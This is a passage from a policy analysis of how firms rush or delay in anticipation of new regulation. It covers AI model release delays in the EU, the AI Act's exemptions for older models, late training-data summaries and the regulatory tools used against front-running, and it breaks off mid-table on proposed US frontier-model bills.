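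This gives a total of 68 delays and non-releases, apparently counting a model twice if it was late in both places. The researchers used public sources to judge the main cause of each. They attributed 56 to regulation, mostly data protection law, and nine to other problems such as a shortage of computing power or a product that was not ready. Models that handled images, sound or video faced more obstacles than those that handled only text.

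Most of the delays did not cut off access to the best technology. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. The EU waited once, in 2024, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was delayed by 71 days, though software developers could use the model from the first day. Meta held back the most, delaying or withholding about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK. In a statement reported by Space War, it blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" for withholding a model that could handle more than text.

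This slowdown differs from the banks' slowdown before Basel III because the GDPR already applied when the first model in the dataset came out. The developers' uncertainty was mostly about how regulators would apply an existing law to AI training, and some waited to find out. Their behaviour fits the earlier argument about the value of waiting, but only part of the slowdown can be an anticipation effect.

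The EU's AI Act is a better test of anticipation because lawmakers adopted it in 2024 and its rules have taken effect in stages. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) lists it among the laws that companies most often cite when they delay products in Europe. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed or stopped any release. Delays became rarer, and in the first five months of 2026, just before the EU could start fining developers, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in the EU or UK. If companies were holding models back for fear of the Act, delays should have become more common.

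Companies may overstate the role of regulation to get looser rules, and GovAI calls its own judgements about causes tentative. The dataset also can't show whether a company brought a launch forward. If a developer had planned a worldwide release for September 2025 and moved it to July to avoid a rule, GovAI would have recorded a release with no delay. Finding such cases would require the developer's original schedule, or an unusual number of launches just before a cut-off date.

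### The AI Act's exemption for older models

The Act set such a date for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. Developers that launched a model in the EU on or after 2 August 2025 had to comply immediately. Those that launched one earlier have until 2 August 2027. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) calls this the "legacy clause".

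The EU AI Act's rules require developers to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, protect them from hackers and report serious incidents. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission has only been able to fine companies since 2 August 2026, up to a maximum of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

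Some of the leniency for older models lasts beyond 2027. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that developers do not have to retrain an older model if this is impossible, if information about its training data is missing, or if retrieving the data would be too burdensome. They must disclose and justify these gaps. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that older models still need a training-data summary.

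The exemption is worth much more if it covers improved versions of an old model. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), published a month before the cut-off date, noted that the law did not settle this. The law firm wanted the exemption to cover every modification, because it would be odd to require documents for a small change when the original model needed none.

The Commission published guidelines later that July. They treat everything a developer builds from one large training run as the same model, so an update should keep the original's launch date, while a model from a new training run should get its own. A different company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if its changes are large, measured mainly by the computing power it uses. Mayer Brown notes that those duties then cover only the changes.

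A developer could therefore have trained a large model, launched a basic version by 1 August 2025 and kept improving it for two years under the exemption.

### Launches around 2 August 2025

The best-known launches of that summer came after the cutoff date for an exemption. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August, and OpenAI released its downloadable gpt-oss models the same day. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) notes that OpenAI then released GPT-5 on 7 August, Google released Gemini 3 in November, and the French company Mistral released its third series in early December.

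Google opened Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to some subscribers on 1 August, one day before the cut-off. But Deep Think was a slower, more thorough way of running a model that Google had already released, so Google probably didn't need to launch it before the cut-off.

OpenAI's choice is the most informative because it had a finished or nearly finished flagship model and more than a year's notice of the cut-off date. Launching six days sooner would have given OpenAI two extra years to bring GPT-5 into compliance, but the company does not seem to have thought this worth doing.

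The decision rule suggests why. Between August 2025 and August 2026 the Commission could not fine anyone, so the expected fine was zero for both exempt and new models. The exemption's main benefit came in the following year. By then OpenAI had launched GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and a two-year exemption is worth little for a model that its maker replaces within months.

Compliance was also fairly cheap. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) points out that small open-source teams published good training-data summaries. The safety duties cost more, but OpenAI, Google and Mistral had already committed to a voluntary code of practice based on the Act. A developer that rushed out a flagship model to save this money would have risked losing customers and damaging its reputation.

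A few famous launches are too little evidence to rule out a rush by smaller companies. A researcher could test for one by counting EU launches in each week of 2025 and comparing the weeks before the cut-off with the same weeks in other years. GovAI's data would allow this for four companies, but they make so few launches in a month that only a large rush would be detectable.

### Complying late instead of launching early

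Developers took advantage of the Act's timetable, mostly by delaying paperwork. In March 2026, seven months after the duty to publish training-data summaries began, Blankvoort and colleagues could find none from the leading developers. They presumed the companies were exploiting the gap before enforcement started. Open Future had suggested the same in December, adding that each company might be waiting for another to publish first.

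OpenAI's documents fit this explanation. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated three days before fines became possible, when the model had already been on sale for more than seven months. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated one day earlier. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers OpenAI's first major model after enforcement began, was ready the day before launch.

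| Model | EU launch | Date on the summary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 | 231 days after launch |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 29 July 2026 | 97 days after launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 1 day before launch |

All three models launched after the cut-off date, so the law already required the summaries. Publishing them late was therefore closer to the stem cell clinics' reliance on weak enforcement than to front-running. A company that expects no penalty for complying late gains little from launching early, which also helps to explain why there was no rush to launch before the cut-off.

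Which models the exemption covers is still somewhat unclear. According to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*, the Commission was still assessing in January 2026 whether newer models had to comply immediately. This depends on what counts as a new model. OpenAI states that none of the three models in the table is a modification of an earlier one, so OpenAI could not use an earlier model's launch date for them.

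Other cases are less clear. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI built Sol from Luna, one summary might cover both. The lab plans to treat them as separate models because both are powerful enough to pose serious risks.

The group's running list, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, later included 80 summaries and 46 models that the group thought should have had one. Among the 46 is Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released as an update to Claude Opus 4. Because Opus 4 came out in May 2025, Anthropic could argue that both are the same model and that it has until August 2027 to publish a summary. Anthropic does not appear to have made this argument, and no other developer appears to have publicly claimed the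 exemption for a particular model.

Microsoft, by contrast, published summaries early for some of its older models. The list includes summaries for Phi-1, Phi-1.5 and Phi-2, which Microsoft released in 2023 and did not have to summarize until August 2027.

The expected penalty for late compliance has risen since fines became possible. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* reported in August that the Commission's AI Office had not yet pursued any company for misconduct. Later that month, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

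### High-risk systems and the 2026 amendment

The Act has a more generous exemption for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps a bank decide who gets a loan. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin does not have to meet them unless its design later changes significantly. This exemption has no general end date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

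The Act essentially equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". This is a change that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance, or a change that gives the system a new purpose. The definition is awkward to apply to older systems, because their developers never had to carry out the assessment. Fixing a display error would presumably not end the exemption. Retraining a recruitment tool on new data might, and using the tool to decide who gets dismissed probably would.

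A developer's customers can also trigger the rules. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a business customer can take over the developer's duties by substantially modifying a high-risk system or by giving another system a high-risk purpose. A developer that leaves its product unchanged therefore cannot guarantee that every customer's version stays outside the rules.

The Act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) gives the amendment's starting date as 27 July, six days earlier. The table shows how the Act now treats existing models and systems.

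| What the rule covers | Launched before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Had to comply by 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until a significant design change |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until a significant design change |

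For recruitment and similar uses, the amendment gave companies 16 more months to launch a system and qualify. Any developer that had rushed to launch by August 2026 would have gained nothing by doing so. Like the evidence from US rulemaking, this shows that a rule's date can move, which makes expensive early launches riskier.

The exemption could still cause a rush in late 2027, because it can last for the life of a product. The Commission explained in its proposal for the amendment that selling one unit before the deadline would cover later units of the same type, provided the design did not change. US e-cigarette makers could qualify for protection with similar ease in 2016, but a product lost its protection if they improved it afterwards. Losing protection in this way would be a bigger drawback for AI software, because developers update it often and competitors' products improve quickly.

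Some developers may hold back instead. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that the technical standards meant to help companies comply did not yet exist and the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft. This makes early compliance difficult. The firm also thinks the Act could lead some companies to delay or withhold features in Europe.

Because the two high-risk cut-off dates are eight months apart, economists who collect the data in time can test whether companies are hurrying to qualify. If they are, launches of recruitment software should peak before December 2027, and launches of AI built into toys or lifts should peak before August 2028. A general AI boom would not produce two peaks at those times.

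The much shorter exemption for content marks probably caused no rush, because it delayed one duty by four months and several large companies were already preparing to comply. Axios reported that Google and Meta said in July they would adopt marking tools, and that Anthropic planned to put a hidden watermark in the text of future Claude models.

### A survey of managers

The only experiment on how expected AI rules affect companies looked at businesses that use AI. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, surveyed more than a thousand US managers in health care, transport and retail. They randomly assigned managers to read about one of four kinds of regulation, while a control group read about the business challenges of AI without any mention of rules:

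- a proposed general law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have made large companies assess their own AI systems
- rules from the agency that oversees the manager's own industry
- existing law on matters such as negligence and discrimination
- California's forthcoming privacy law

Managers who read about the general law planned to use AI in about 16 per cent fewer business processes. This is roughly half a process per company, based on the average of 3.4 given in Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, the researchers' account of the 2022 version of their study. These managers also planned to spend about 3 percentage points more of their AI budget on strategy, and less on training staff and buying software.

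The random assignment makes this a cleaner comparison than any of the evidence on chips or model launches, but it is unclear whether the managers were responding to an expected rule. All four texts reduced their plans to use AI, including the one about laws already in force, so a reminder of legal risk may have been enough to cause the reduction.

The results by company size are consistent with this. Plans to use AI fell most among companies with less than $10 million in revenue. The proposed law would have applied mainly to companies that had at least $50 million in revenue or held personal information on more than a million people. Many of the managers who became most cautious therefore worked for companies the law would not have covered.

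The managers surveyed also had no reason to hurry. They were asked about their plans for the next year, and the texts did not offer lenient treatment to companies that adopted AI before a certain date. The survey measured intentions, which managers could change freely. Most of them would have been buying AI tools or adapting them for their own business, whereas the chip buyers and model developers were making much larger commitments. The survey, which predates ChatGPT, is best read as evidence that talk of regulation can make AI's business customers more cautious when there is no deadline to beat.

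### Robotaxis and data centres

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, shortly before a state law requiring permits for driverless vehicles took effect. Elon Musk, its chief executive, had announced the timing months before the legislature passed the law, which is evidence against front-running even though the order of events suggests it. Tesla also had a competitive reason to launch, because Waymo already ran driverless taxis in several cities. Services already on the road would still need the permit, so launching early could give Tesla a few extra months of operation but no lasting exemption.

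A pause on new data centres could create a stronger incentive to act early. On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an order pausing data-centre permits for a year, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). Building a data centre takes years, but a developer can prepare an application much faster. Developers who expect a pause therefore have reason to file early, even for sites they may never build on, but only if the pause exempts pending applications.

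Permit records would show which of these happened. A researcher could compare the number of applications in the weeks before a pause with that in neighbouring states that had not proposed one, then check how many early applicants went on to build. If a large share abandoned their projects, that would suggest developers had filed mainly to keep their place.

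## How regulators have prevented or undone early deployment

Data-centre developers gain nothing by filing early if New York's pause covers applications that were already pending. Most other tools against front-running also remove either the reward for hurrying or the time to do it. The rest recover the profits afterwards or reduce the losses from waiting for the new rule.

### Rules that take effect at once

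Governments sometimes bring a rule into force on the day they announce it, so that people who didn't expect it have no time to act first.

In October 2023 the US government cut short a rush to ship AI chips to China by bringing forward the start of tighter export controls. It announced the controls on 17 October, as Nvidia (2023) told investors the same day. The rule, published in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was due to take effect on 17 November. Lim's *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (2023) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia had already completed its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some of those for 2024 before the deadline. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reports that on 23 October officials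 told the company the controls already applied to its most powerful data-centre chips. This left Nvidia six days instead of 31 to deliver those chips and put more than $5 billion of orders for 2024 at risk.

Nvidia's shipments in those six days, and what it could have shipped by November, are not public, so we don't know how large a rush the government prevented. The surprise seems to have cost Nvidia little at first. In a filing quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*, the company expected no meaningful near-term loss because demand in the rest of the world was so strong. In April 2025 the government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 chip, also without notice, which left more than two thirds of the reported orders undelivered.

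The Bureau of Industry and Security defended short notice by pointing to its October 2022 chip controls, which took effect within two weeks. It argued that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire chip-making equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

Short notice made the 2022 rule harder to follow. One commenter told the bureau that only a small group of experts could fully understand the rule, and that other companies might block legal sales to be safe. Another thought the bureau had not been ready to advise the public on it. The bureau denied that the rule was so difficult, but it simplified the required calculations a year later and accepted that consulting industry beforehand can reduce unintended consequences.

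Surprise may also work less well once people expect it. Chinese companies ordered H20s and Samsung memory before the government announced any restriction on them, so a reputation for acting without notice may simply lead buyers to rush earlier. Buyers who act on rumours take a bigger risk, because the restriction may never come.

### When US agencies can skip notice

Congress has largely exempted export controls from the usual rulemaking procedure. For most other US rules, the agency must first publish a proposal and take comments, unless it has "good cause" to skip these steps because they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, says good cause includes cases in which advance notice would defeat the rule's purpose.

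Courts accepted this reason during the oil crisis of the 1970s. In *Nader v. Sawhill*, officials had raised the maximum price of some domestic oil without warning. The court agreed that producers who knew of the increase in advance could have held oil back to sell it for more, which would have made the shortage worse. In another case, the court accepted that companies warned of a price freeze might have rushed to raise prices before it began, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025).

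Agencies have had less success outside price controls. In 1992 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission argued that developers would speed up environmentally damaging projects if they knew stricter permit requirements were coming. A federal appeals court rejected the argument because the commission had no evidence that developers would or could do so. The court reasoned that a company can change a price overnight but plans a construction project long in advance.

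The Department of Homeland Security lost twice when it used a similar argument to skip notice and comment on asylum rules. It predicted that more people would cross the border during a comment period to get in under the old procedures. The appeals court wanted stronger evidence, partly because notice of a rule often, or even always, causes a temporary increase in whatever the rule restricts, so accepting that reason alone would let agencies skip notice most of the time.

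These decisions fit the evidence that people rush most when an activity is easy to bring forward. An agency restricting something people can buy in a day would have a stronger case than one restricting pipelines, especially if it could point to measured surges like the one in Oregon gun sales. It would probably still have to show that the rush would do serious harm, since courts regard some increase as normal.

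Agencies often use the good-cause exception, though mostly for reasons other than preventing a rush. The Congressional Research Service cites an official study which found that, from 2003 to 2010, agencies issued 35 per cent of major rules without a proposal and claimed good cause for 77 per cent of those, or about 27 per cent of all major rules. The study did not count how many of these rules agencies issued to prevent a rush.

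A court can cancel a rule if the agency had no good cause to skip advance notice and comment, but the agency can often avoid this by taking comments afterwards and issuing a final version. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes a recent example. In July 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postponed pollution deadlines for steel plants without notice. It issued a final rule that December, and in July 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed the challenge to the original rule because the court could provide "no meaningful relief".

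The steel plants got more time to comply, so the exception can reward companies for delaying as well as stop them from rushing. Hart-Curran and Kranz argue that the Trump administration has stretched the exception to deregulate quickly.

In *Preliminary Injunctive Regulation*, Lin argues that the exception is the best available way for regulators to act quickly on a new technology before it becomes entrenched. His study of the EPA's past use of the exception did not support fears of abuse, but Hart-Curran and Kranz's examples give reason to doubt that this will always be true.

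### Freezing activity while officials write the rules

A moratorium bans new activity for a limited period while officials decide on permanent rules. This lets a government announce its plans and consult people without giving them time to act before the rules take effect.

Building on steep or wet land around Lake Tahoe, on the border between California and Nevada, sends more sediment into the lake, which feeds algae and turns its famously clear water green. In 1980 Congress approved an agreement between the two states that required the Tahoe Regional Planning Agency to set environmental standards and then write a plan to meet them. *Lake Tahoe Clarity and Takings Jurisprudence* (Kahn) explains that the agency stopped most house building and all commercial building on the most sensitive land in the meantime. When the agency missed the plan's August 1983 deadline, it suspended all project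 approvals until it adopted a plan in April 1984. The two freezes lasted 32 months in total.

Landowners sued. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and a trial court ruled that the agency had to compensate the landowners because they could not use their land in that period. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), holding that a temporary ban does not automatically require compensation and that courts should look at the facts of each case, including how long the ban lasts.

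The Supreme Court was partly concerned about front-running. Dumas (2003), in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, quotes the Court's warning that officials who had to pay for every moratorium might rush their planning or stop using moratoria. Landowners would then have a reason to build before a plan was in place, "fostering inefficient and ill-conceived growth". The Court accepted that this incentive exists without requiring the kind of evidence that the energy commission had failed to provide in 1992. However, it was deciding whether a government must pay for a freeze, not whether an agency may skip consultation.

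The Tahoe freeze stopped construction on the land it covered, since the agency would not approve any. It is unknown how many owners would otherwise have rushed to build, and Kahn, who was a lawyer for the agency when he wrote, doesn't give an estimate.

The main drawback was delay. A court blocked the 1984 plan after California and an environmental group challenged it, and building remained severely restricted until a new plan took effect in 1987. According to the California Planning & Development Report, the dissenting judges objected that the freeze had really lasted nearly six years. The Institute for Justice (2002), a law firm that supports property rights, complained that the ruling would make it harder to hold governments accountable for using procedural manoeuvres to stop people building homes.

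The Supreme Court shared some of this concern and suggested that courts should be especially sceptical of a moratorium longer than a year. A fixed end date would help, but a government that knows it can extend the moratorium has less reason to finish its plan. A moratorium can also itself cause a rush if officials debate it publicly for months before adopting it.

### Setting the cut-off date at the announcement

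A government can give plenty of notice of a rule without causing a rush if it sets the cut-off date for lenient treatment on or before the day it announces the rule, so that anyone who starts later gains nothing from the notice. President Bush did this with stem cell lines in 2001.

The e-cigarette rush shows how much the choice of cut-off date can matter. The US Food and Drug Administration announced its rule on 5 May 2016 but set the cut-off at 8 August. If it had used the announcement date instead, companies would still have had three months to prepare, but they could not have kept a product on sale after August by shipping a box of prototypes to one shop in July.

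Tax authorities use a version of this called an anti-forestalling rule. From 1 January 2025, the British government charged 20 per cent value added tax (VAT) on private school fees. HM Treasury's *Applying VAT to Private School Fees* (2024) explains how, without such a rule, parents could have avoided the tax by paying early. VAT normally depends on the law in force when a school provides its teaching, but if parents pay before then, the law on the date of payment can apply instead. A family that paid £75,000 in autumn 2024 for five years of schooling might have avoided up to £15,000 of tax this way.

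The government therefore taxed fees for terms starting in January 2025 or later if parents paid them on or after 29 July 2024, the day it published the draft law and the details of the policy. The Treasury said this would protect tax revenue and be fair to parents who could not afford to pay years of fees at once. Tax Adviser's *Private school fees*, written for accountants, also considered the rule reasonable because it was fair to those parents.

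The rule removed the benefit of paying early in the last five months of 2024, but some parents had already paid. The Labour Party had promised the tax before it won the July election, and the Treasury acknowledged reports that more parents than usual had been prepaying. It left most of those payments to the ordinary tax rules, but warned that officials would challenge schemes in which parents had paid a lump sum before the school had set the fees for particular terms.

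An earlier cut-off date would have covered more of these parents, but it would also have taxed payments made before anyone could read the draft law. Even with the July date, the law had to be retroactive, because Parliament did not pass the change until March 2025.

Most early cut-off dates don't raise this problem, because the government is only declining to exempt products launched after the announcement. A company can still sell such a product until the rule takes effect, and then has to comply like everyone else.

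### Making exemptions shorter and easier to lose

A government that wants to exempt existing activity can limit how long the exemption lasts. In the earlier worked example, a firm hurried because a lasting exemption would save it $40 million. If the exemption ended after a few years and saved only $15 million, the firm would wait.

The EU set expiry dates on its exemptions for crypto companies and older general-purpose AI models. The leading AI developers did not rush to qualify, though the exemption's short length was only one of several reasons. Expiry dates work only if the government keeps to them, which the US Food and Drug Administration did not do with e-cigarettes.

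Regulators can also narrow an exemption by ending it when the owner makes a major change. The US government has done this with coal power plants since 1977, when Congress added a permit system, now called New Source Review, to the Clean Air Act. The owner of an older plant needed a permit, and usually modern pollution controls, for a physical or operating change that significantly increased emissions. Routine maintenance did not count.

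Deciding what was routine proved very hard. Replacing a worn part is ordinary maintenance, but replacing enough of them can keep a plant running for another 20 years. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that a Wisconsin utility's plan to overhaul an ageing plant went beyond routine maintenance. In 1999 the government sued seven utilities, partly over work they had finished years before. In 2003 the EPA tried to settle the question by treating a replacement as routine if it cost no more than 20 per cent of the price of a new unit. A court rejected this rule in 2006 because the law covers "any physical change" that increases emissions.

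The economists James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram (2012) tested whether the system discouraged owners from upgrading old plants. They found some evidence that tougher enforcement reduced investment at the plants most at risk of losing their exemption, but no clear effect on emissions.

The EU's AI Act may create similar disputes over which updates end a high-risk system's exemption. Some developers might also put off useful repairs to keep the exemption. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by stating that security and safety fixes do not count as significant changes.

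### Taking back the gains

If a company has already profited by breaking the law, a regulator may be able to obtain disgorgement, an order to give up those profits. Unlike a fine, the amount depends on what the company gained, so a large company cannot treat it as a small cost of doing business. Telegram, for example, had to return far more money after its token sale than it paid as a penalty.

US courts have limited this power. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could generally recover no more than a company's net profits, and that the money should normally go to victims. The next year it ruled that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, could not seek such payments directly from a court under the law it had relied on for decades.

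The FTC has also ordered companies to delete data and the models they built with it. In 2021 it settled allegations that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled people about its use of face recognition and kept photos after promising to delete them. Everalbum had to delete photos and videos from closed accounts, along with any face recognition models it had built with users' pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy models built with data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' permission.

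If a regulator ordered a company to delete only its data, the company would keep most of the benefit of having collected it. A company that had trained a model on a million photographs, for example, could delete the photographs and keep selling the model. An order to delete both the data and the model removes this advantage.

Regulators cannot easily check whether a company has deleted a model. A copy can fit on a portable drive, and the company may have used the model's output to train another one. Deletion can also destroy value that came from lawful data, because developers usually cannot remove the influence of a few records without retraining. We don't know whether the orders have discouraged other companies. Everalbum had closed its app before the settlement, so we can learn little from its case about how an order would affect a large company that depended on its model.

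These orders apply only when a company has broken an existing law. A front-runner usually acts legally, so it has no illegal profits to give up. For example, before a privacy law is passed, the FTC could act against a company that lied to people to collect their data, but not against one that collected the same data honestly and legally. A legislature would need a special tax or a retroactive law to take lawful gains.

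### Softening the cliff

A government can also make it less costly to wait for a rule. If costs rise gradually, a company saves less by acting just before each increase.

US truck standards show the limits of this approach. In *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), a federal appeals court noted that the EPA had given manufacturers nine years to cut nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy diesel engines by 95 per cent. The agency adopted the rule in 2001, with soot limits starting in 2007 and nitrogen oxide limits phased in between 2007 and 2010.

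The long lead time helped manufacturers develop cleaner engines, but haulage companies still rushed to buy trucks before the 2007 stage took effect. Phasing in the nitrogen oxide limits may have made the rush smaller than a single deadline would have, though this can't be tested. The phase-in also let manufacturers sell dirtier new engines for up to three more years.

Governments can also reward early compliance. Manufacturers earned credits from the EPA for engines cleaner than the rules required, and could use them later. This gives companies a reason to bring forward cleaner products instead of dirtier ones. But one manufacturer, Navistar, used its saved credits to keep selling engines that missed the 2010 limit. When the credits were about to run out, the EPA let manufacturers pay a penalty of up to $1,919 per engine instead. A court struck down that decision because the EPA had made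 it without notice, and one company's difficulty in complying was not an emergency that excused this.

Credits are therefore safest when they are limited in number and expire. Otherwise, the government may get the improvement early but lose it later, and companies that spent money on schedule may have to compete with one that didn't.

The US Fish and Wildlife Service offered safe harbour agreements to forest owners who might otherwise cut their pines early to keep woodpeckers away. An owner promised to protect the habitat of the woodpeckers already present and to do some helpful work, such as clearing undergrowth. In return, the owner would face no new restrictions if more birds arrived.

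Suppose an owner has two woodpecker colonies when the agreement begins and five a decade later. The owner has to keep enough habitat for two and may eventually log the rest. The owner can therefore let trees grow old without the risk that made owners cut them early.

Under the agreements, the government gives up some control over future habitat to get more habitat now. If timber prices rise, owners might log land that the Endangered Species Act would otherwise have protected. There is no good estimate of how much early cutting the agreements prevented. The government moved the woodpecker from endangered to the less serious category of threatened in 2024, but work on public land also contributed a lot to the recovery.

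The Tahoe agency's 1987 plan also softened its permanent restrictions by giving owners of vacant plots a development right. They could sell it to someone with more suitable land, even if their own plot was too sensitive to build on. Kahn presents this partly as a way to give such owners some economic value. It also weakens the race to develop, because owners can keep part of their land's value without building. However, the payment may be much less than the right to build was worth, and the system only works if there are buyers.

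### The case against surprise and retroactive rules

A retroactive rule changes the legal consequences of what people have already done, as the school-fee law did for payments made before Parliament passed it, while a surprise rule applies only to what people do from then on. Critics object to both partly because people need to be able to plan.

Businesses and families make long commitments under the law as it stands. Some parents had always paid school fees in advance, for example, but the July 2024 cut-off treated their later payments like those of parents trying to avoid VAT. People may also avoid useful investments if they cannot rely on current law. Companies cut capital spending when they faced more proposed US rules, which suggests that this does happen.

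This objection is weaker when people hurried because they expected the rule, since they were betting that they could act before the law changed, not relying on it to stay the same. As Kaplow's comparison with flood risk suggests, protecting them would encourage others to hurry too. But officials usually cannot tell who was hurrying, so any simple cut-off date will also affect some people who were not.

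Critics also argue that people deserve fair notice, because nobody can obey a law that does not exist yet. This is a strong objection to punishing past conduct, but a weaker one to withdrawing a tax advantage or refusing an exemption, particularly when the government has published the terms. Parents who paid fees in August 2024, for example, could read the draft law before they paid, though Parliament had not yet passed it.

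Rules written without consultation may be worse. Seidenfeld (2024), in *Rethinking the Good Cause Exception to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, notes that scholars credit consultation with more carefully drafted rules that reflect a wider range of views. The 2022 chip controls support this, since the government had to simplify them a year later.

An agency can act quickly by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments, and correcting any mistakes afterward. This works only if the agency follows through. The Congressional Research Service cites an analysis which found that agencies never replaced 69 per cent of their interim rules under President Obama and 82 per cent in President Trump's first term, though some of those rules may have needed no changes. Congress has considered a bill under which many interim rules would expire after 180 days unless the agency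 had begun the normal rulemaking procedure. Agencies could still act quickly, but they would have a reason to consider the public's comments.

US law allows some retroactivity, within limits. The Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws. For other laws, the Supreme Court held in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) that courts should assume a law does not change the consequences of past conduct unless Congress clearly intended it to. An agency generally cannot issue retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly given it that power.

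Later that year the Court upheld a retroactive tax law in *United States v. Carlton*. Congress had created a tax deduction for estates that sold shares to a company's employee ownership plan, but forgot to require that the shares had belonged to the person who died. In December 1986 Jerry Carlton, who was managing an estate, bought 1.5 million shares and sold them to such a plan two days later. He lost about $600,000 on the shares but cut the estate's tax bill by $2.5 million. A year later Congress closed the loophole and backdated the change to before his purchase.

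Carlton had followed the law as written, and the Court accepted that he had relied on it. It still ruled against him because Congress had a legitimate purpose in correcting a costly mistake, acted promptly and made the change retroactive by only slightly more than a year. "Tax legislation is not a promise," the Court wrote. A law that applied retroactively to the previous ten years, or singled out people the government disliked, would be harder to defend.

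Regulators often don't need retroactive powers to deal with front-running. In *Landgraf* the Court gave the example of someone who starts building a casino before the government bans gambling. The ban ruins the project, but that alone does not make the ban retroactive, because it applies only to gambling from then on. Similarly, a government can usually apply a new safety rule to products already on sale without penalising earlier sales.

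A cut-off date set at the announcement is therefore often the best of these tools. It requires no secrecy, gives officials time to consult and does not punish anyone for what they did before the announcement. It works less well for goods that buyers can stockpile beyond the government's reach, such as chips sent abroad. For those goods, short notice may be the only effective option. A cut-off date also cannot stop people who act earlier, on an election promise or a rumour.

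The table shows how each tool changes the earlier decision rule, in which a firm hurries if V + p × g × C > H + F.

| Tool | Example | Term it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect | October 2023 chip controls | Raises H, the cost of hurrying, because there is little time left. A complete surprise also keeps the firm's estimate of p, the chance of the rule, low |
| Moratorium | Lake Tahoe | Lowers V, the value of the extra months, and raises F, the expected penalties, for anyone who starts during the freeze |
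| Cut-off date at the announcement | Stem cell lines in 2001 | Cuts g, the chance of an exemption, to zero for later starters |
| Anti-forestalling rule | UK school fees | Cuts g to zero for payments from the cut-off date |
| Expiry date | EU rules for older AI models | Lowers C, the compliance cost that an exempt firm avoids |
| Loss of exemption after a major change | US coal power plants | Lowers C, because the saving ends when the owner upgrades |
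| Disgorgement or model deletion | Telegram, Everalbum | Raises F, but only if the firm broke an existing law |
| Phase-in | US truck standards | Lowers C at each stage |
| Credits for early compliance | US truck engines | Lower C, because the firm can use them to meet the rule |
| Safe harbour agreement | Woodpecker landowners | Lowers C, because new birds bring no new restrictions |

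## Whether AI safety or AI welfare rules would cause early deployment

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three major bills to regulate frontier models. None is law, and there is no sign so far that a company has trained or released a model sooner because of them. Whether companies would do so depends mostly on what triggers each rule, how much lead time it gives and how it treats existing models.

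### What the 2026 proposals would mean for existing models

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models that a developer trains with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model. Starting a training run before the bill passed would therefore not exempt the run.

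The bill's main duties would start at different times.

| Duty | Who has it | Start | Covers models already in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
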